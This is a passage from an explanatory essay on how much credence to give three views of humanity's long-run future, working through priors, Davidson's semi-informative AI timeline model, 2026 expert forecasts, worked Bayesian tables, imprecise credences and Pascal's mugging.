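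The claim about evidence fits humanity's long-run future well, since no evidence compels belief in any of the three views. The claim about common sense fits less well, because the belief that humans will go extinct may be wrong but is not bizarre. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay, evelynciara, pointed out that species come and go all the time, and that many people expect humans to go extinct too.

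Crazyism also does not answer MacAskill's charge that it is fishy to believe we live at the hinge of history. That belief makes people more important in their own eyes, whereas believing that the United States is conscious does not. The wish to feel important can bias people toward a strange belief, even on a topic where some strange belief must be true.

Crazyism does support refusing to dismiss a view merely because it offends common sense. Schwitzgebel notes that the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun may have been crazy, in his sense, until the evidence became strong enough. For questions that remain open, his *The Weirdness of the World* advises readers to "distribute your credence across a wide range of bizarre options". That advice rules out putting all of one's credence in one view, but it does not specify how much each view should get.

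## How should probability be spread across the three views?

Schwitzgebel advises spreading credence over many strange options, without specifying how much each should get. The simplest choice is to give each of the three views a third. This follows the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another.

Giving each possibility an equal share produces different results depending on how the possibilities are listed. Splitting the skeptical view into its five routes (impossible engineering, unwillingness, settlements that fail, extinction and outside interference) makes seven possibilities, so the skeptical view gets 5/7, or 71%, and the other two views get 14% each. Keeping the skeptical view whole but separating a delay of 500 years from one of 100,000 gives the conservative view 50% and the others 25% each. Asking first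 whether expansion will ever happen, and only then when, gives the skeptical view 50% and the others 25% each. The way the possibilities are listed has no effect on what will happen, so it should not change anyone's forecast, and giving each view a third needs reasons just as any other split does.

### Karnofsky's figures from 2021

Karnofsky's own numbers come from separate essays with different purposes. In the essay that set out the three views, Karnofsky put the skeptical possibilities together at more than 50%. A later essay on the burden of proof contains a chain of three estimates. Karnofsky gave about a 2/3 chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. If it did, he saw at least a 1/2 chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that also happened, he saw at least a 1/2 chance that whoever or whatever replaced them would be able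 to create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Together these give

2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6 ≈ 17%.

With more than 50% for the skeptical view and at least 17% for the radical view, less than a third remains for the conservative view. A split of 55% skeptical, 20% radical and 25% conservative would fit everything he wrote.

This reconstruction is loose because the chain ends with the ability to fill the galaxy, while the three outcomes concern whether anyone does so. If a quarter of the civilizations that could expand did not, the 17% would fall to 12.5%. But Karnofsky gave the last two steps as minimums, and raising both to 70% would lift the total to 33%.

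In July 2025, after joining Anthropic, he gave a figure for a narrower question in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks that once each AI system could do AI research about as well as a person, there would be a 50/50 chance that the next six to twelve months would bring as much progress as the previous several years. This bears on how suddenly the world might change after transformative AI arrives, but it does not revise his credences in the three views.

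### Years or orders of magnitude?

Dates raise the same problem as lists. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to two centimetres. If you spread your credence evenly over edge length, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having an edge of one centimetre or less. If you spread it evenly over volume, the chance is 1/8, even though both ways of spreading credence seem to express complete ignorance about the cube.

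Now suppose that humanity will reach technological maturity at some point in the next 100,000 years. An even spread over years gives the next century

100 / 100,000 = 0.1%.

But perhaps what we don't know is the order of magnitude, meaning whether the wait will be tens, hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of years. An even spread over orders of magnitude gives the same credence to each tenfold range. There are four such ranges between 10 years and 100,000, and the one from 10 to 100 years gets 25%. In general, if the possible waits run from *A* to *B* years, the chance of a wait between *a* and *b* is

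log(*b*/*a*) ÷ log(*B*/*A*).

The second method depends only weakly on the longest wait allowed. Extending it from 100,000 years to a billion lowers the next century's share from 25% to 12.5%, whereas under an even spread over years the share falls to 1 in 10 million. The shortest wait matters more. Allowing maturity after one year instead of ten raises the next century's share from 25% to 40%.

A more serious weakness is that this method measures time from today. If people had applied it at the start of each of the last 100 centuries, they would have given 25% credence each time to reaching maturity within the century. At those odds, the chance of maturity not arriving in any of them is about 1 in 3 trillion. Karnofsky recognized a similar problem with his timeline of the galaxy. In a footnote, he considered measuring time on a logarithmic scale from the year 2100, which would make the chart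 look least strange, but admitted that this choice of axis would presuppose his conclusion.

We could instead measure time from the start of some relevant activity and spread credence evenly over the logarithm of that time. The resulting probabilities depend on which activity we choose.

| How credence is spread | Next 100 years, if maturity comes within 100,000 | With a 50% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
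| Evenly over years | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| By logarithm since civilization began (10,000 years ago) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| By logarithm since the Scientific Revolution (500 years ago) | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| By logarithm since the first computers (80 years ago) | 11% | 6% |
| By logarithm from today, starting at 10 years | 25% | 12.5% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 250, and none uses evidence about AI progress. An even spread over years seems hard to defend, because it gives a century with millions of researchers the same probability as one in which civilization has collapsed. It is less clear which of the other rows is best. The last two suit someone who thinks computers are the main route to maturity, but the radical view has to show that as part of its case.

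### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) is the most careful attempt to choose a prior of this kind. It estimates a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, the figure Karnofsky cites, using only the effort researchers have put in since the field began in 1956 and the fact that they have not yet succeeded.

He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used for the hinge of history. By the end of 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that they would also fail in each of the next 16 was

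65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

which leaves a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036. But the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, 1956, which is absurd.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year directly. Call it 1 in *X*. With his preferred setting for how quickly failure should change one's mind, the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

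*m* ÷ (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Laplace's rule corresponds to an *X* of 2. Davidson thought values between 100 and 1,000 were reasonable for an ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His central value of 300 gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036.

Counting years ignores the growth of the field, so he also counted researchers' work and computing power. Both were growing fast, so the next 16 years would contain a larger share of all the effort ever made. The central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% when he counted work and to 15% when he counted computing power. He then gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build such AI, and adjusted the weights by how well each version had predicted the failures so far. The combined result was 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs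 he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson replies in his report that research need not literally consist of separate trials, as long as the resulting spread of credence over the total effort required is reasonable. That answers the objection about trials, but *X* affects the result more than any other input, and its value still rests on rough comparisons with other technologies.

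The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. If nobody has yet built AI that meets Davidson's demanding definition, the version that counts years puts the chance of success between now and 2036 at

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) ≈ 2.6%.

The method treats the last six years only as six more failures, although AI improved enormously during them. It deliberately leaves out such progress so that people can add that evidence afterwards.

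### What forecasters expect now

Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts were not unusual among those who had studied the question. His *AI Timelines* reports that a survey of AI researchers implied about a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060 and 70% by 2100, and that a comparison of AI systems with the human brain gave about 80% by 2100. He also warned that the subject had no established field of experts, and that AI researchers did not seem to have thought very hard about it.

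*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts on a more exact question, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). The question defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

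The dates are conditional on the event happening this century, so their probabilities need to be multiplied by the 80% chance that it does. This implies that experts give the event roughly a 20% chance of happening by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

Individual forecasters who follow AI closely often expect it sooner. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that would double the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He thinks most people should have a similarly broad spread, because informed people disagree and nobody has good grounds to assume everyone else is wrong.

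Forecasts of AI that automates its own development moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that an AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering) gives almost a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about twice the author's previous estimate.

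| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Human-level AI, ignoring evidence of progress | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, 2/3 by 2100 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Ord for Forethought, 2026 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
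| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |

Moving from Davidson's 20% by 2100 to the panel's 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a Bayes factor of 16. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ. Still, 16 is a modest factor for several years of detailed evidence, and far smaller than the 11 million that MacAskill's prior required for the hinge of history.

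Later dates also remain possible. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says his expected date moved about a year earlier, but he still sees a real chance that progress will be slower. AI systems are much better at well-defined tasks with quick feedback than at messy ones such as running a shop, and nobody has found a good way to measure whether that gap is closing.

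### What the forecasts leave out

None of these forecasts is about technological maturity. The panel's definition excludes physical work, so a world with no self-replicating factories could meet it. The panel also judged how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave an average chance of only 11% that AI would reach the top level, comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. Both groups thought AI would most likely be as important as electricity, two levels below the top.

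A few questions on Metaculus come closer to galactic expansion. In will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, 46 forecasters put the chance at 0.3%. In a related question, 28 forecasters expected humanity's energy use five years after AGI to be about 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, a little over twice what it is now. The Sun puts out about eight trillion times that much each year. In Jgalt (2020), *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?*, 83 forecasters put the chance of launching such a self-replicating spacecraft at 10%.

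The 0.3% is strong evidence that forecasters don't expect a leap to maturity within five years. It is much weaker evidence about the radical view, which allows more time. If artificial general intelligence arrived in 2050, 50 years of this century would remain. The 10% for a probe is surprisingly high by comparison, but it comes from a small group who had little to gain from accuracy on such a distant question and may not have thought about it for long.

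So anyone who wants a figure for the radical view has to supply the later steps, as Karnofsky did. Replacing his 2/3 with the panel's 80% raises his result only from 17% to 20%. A person who accepted the 80% but gave each of the two later steps a chance of 1 in 5 would get

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%.

The disagreement about what follows human-level AI now matters more than the disagreement about whether it will arrive this century.

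### A worked example

A calculation that covers all three outcomes can show which inputs matter most. It can start from the prior in the bottom row of the earlier table, which assigns 12.5% to expansion this century or soon after, 37.5% to later expansion, and 50% to no expansion ever. This makes the simplifying assumption that maturity and expansion come together.

The table gives the conservative view a factor of 1 for each piece of evidence and compares the other two views with it, which is the easiest way to handle three outcomes. The factors are invented, but they have some basis in the evidence.

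| | Radical | Conservative | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Factor for recent progress in AI | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Factor for the empty sky and our early birth | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prior × both factors | 50 | 37.5 | 200 |
| Resulting credence | 17% | 13% | 70% |

The last row is each product divided by their total, 287.5. The factor of 4 is well below the 16 for human-level AI because such AI could arrive while maturity is still centuries away. The skeptical view gets a 2 because many skeptical futures also contain advanced AI, such as those where it helps to destroy humanity or where a mature civilization stays at home. The other 2 is a cautious allowance for two disputed arguments, neither of which changes the balance between the radical and conservative views.

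The radical credence happens to match Karnofsky's 17%, but other inputs give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Radical | Conservative | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 13% | 70% |
| Prior spread evenly over years (0.05%, 49.95%, 50%) | 0.08% | 20% | 80% |
| Prior measured from the first computers (6%, 44%, 50%) | 9% | 16% | 75% |
| Prior for "never" lowered to 10% (22.5%, 67.5%, 10%) | 46% | 34% | 20% |
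| No evidence from AI (all factors 1) | 8% | 25% | 67% |
| Stronger evidence from AI (16, 1, 2) | 46% | 9% | 46% |
| No allowance for the sky or early birth | 27% | 20% | 53% |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.)

The result depends most on how probability is spread over time. If it is spread evenly over years, the evidence from AI would have to favour the radical view over the conservative one by a factor of about 1,050, instead of 4, to bring the radical view to 17%. People who agree about what AI has done so far can therefore still disagree widely about how likely the radical view is.

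Adding the panel's 80% to this table as further evidence would be a mistake, because the experts had already seen AI's recent progress when they answered. Multiplying by one factor for that progress and another for their forecast would count the same facts twice.

### Allowing for mistakes

Each row assumes that its own method is right. A person who prefers the even spread over years gets a credence of 0.08% in the radical view, but might allow a 10% chance that the logarithmic prior is better. Averaging the two results gives

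0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 17% ≈ 1.8%,

more than 20 times the original figure. Doubt has much less effect in the other direction. Someone at 17% who gives the even spread a 10% chance drops only to about 16%. Very low credences are fragile, because a small chance of being wrong about the method can easily outweigh the number that the method produced.

Doubt can also push people away from 50%. A mistake in the reasoning might hide reasons for a lower figure, and a forecast with several steps can fail at any of them. If someone gives the radical view 17%, but then decides there is a 30% chance that the whole argument for early maturity is confused, in which case they would give it only 1%, their average is about 12%.

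### Ranges instead of single numbers

In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, MichaelStJules gives a range for large-scale settlement, 10% to 90%, rather than a single number. In the worked example, the radical view gets about 57% of the total credence in expansion, whenever it happens. Applying that share to MichaelStJules's range gives the radical view between 6% and 51%. If the share could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, the radical view's range widens to between 0.5% and 54%.

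A range can simply be a way to test a decision. If a plan looks good at both 0.5% and 54%, nobody needs to settle on a number. But some philosophers hold that no single credence is justified when the evidence is this poor, and that a reasonable person's opinion is the whole range, which they call an *imprecise credence*. This would explain why raising the radical view's probability from 17% to 18% seems to need a reason that nobody has.

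Adam Elga objects in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that imprecise credences give poor guidance. Suppose someone is offered two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first has a positive expected profit only if the claim's probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Someone whose credence runs from 10% to 90% has no clear reason to take either bet and might turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply with a rule for considering the bets together, but they then need to say which rule.

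The ends of the range are also open to question. If nothing justifies choosing 50% over 51%, it is hard to justify stopping at 10% instead of 5%. Ranges are most useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on judgement, and a range as wide as 0.5% to 54% shows that this conclusion depends on it almost entirely.

### Small chances of vast stakes

People often act on chances well below 50%. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the warning just because the experts also think it quite possible that nothing will happen. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists the same mistake, describing it as treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. A credence of 17% in the radical view, or even 3%, would justify some preparation if it could help.

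Karnofsky accepts some risk of self-delusion for the same reason. A person who waits for a firm expert consensus before acting on any strange claim will avoid many false alarms but will be late if one turns out to be true and urgent. His argument is strongest for inexpensive steps, such as research and planning. Expensive steps require a higher credence in the claim, because acting on a false alarm also does harm.

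The future of the galaxy makes the stakes far larger than a town's. Suppose that someone gives the radical view a credence of 1%, and that if it is true, their project has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a trillion trillion future people good lives that they would otherwise lack. The expected number of people helped is

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 10²⁴ = 10¹⁶.

At a credence of 1%, the expected number of people is more than a million times the present population. At one in a trillion, it is still a million, and the project would still look better than most charities. Because the calculation supports the same action at both credences, we can't use it to distinguish a serious forecast from a wild guess.

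Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) presents this problem as a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a magical reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile. Most people conclude that Pascal should keep his wallet, and some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a certain level.

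Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show a drawback of such a rule in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 0.999 probability of working. Most people would accept. He then offers 100 years at 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems just as good as the one before, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. To avoid almost certain death, the person must at some point refuse a swap that would multiply the reward by ten for a tiny extra risk. There is no obvious point at which to refuse.

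A credence of 1% or 17% is far higher than the probabilities in these stories. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than either. The chance that one person's effort changes the outcome may be tiny, but that is also true of voting or giving up a polluting product, where many people's small chances add up to a substantial effect. The objection is much stronger against someone who gives the radical view a credence of one in a billion and relies on the size of the galaxy to make the expected value large.

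Someone who believes that nothing from Earth will ever leave the solar system can still support preparing for advanced AI. If a policy reduced by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, without counting anyone in the future.

The size of the stakes also doesn't determine when to act. Ord notes that starting a research field or training students may achieve little if AI transforms the world within three years, but a great deal if it takes 20. He therefore recommends that people working on AI collectively prepare for both. The same reasoning applies over longer periods. A donor who gives similar credence to the radical and conservative views has some reason to fund work on AI now, and some reason to fund things that would still be useful centuries from now, such as the stores of knowledge that could help survivors rebuild.
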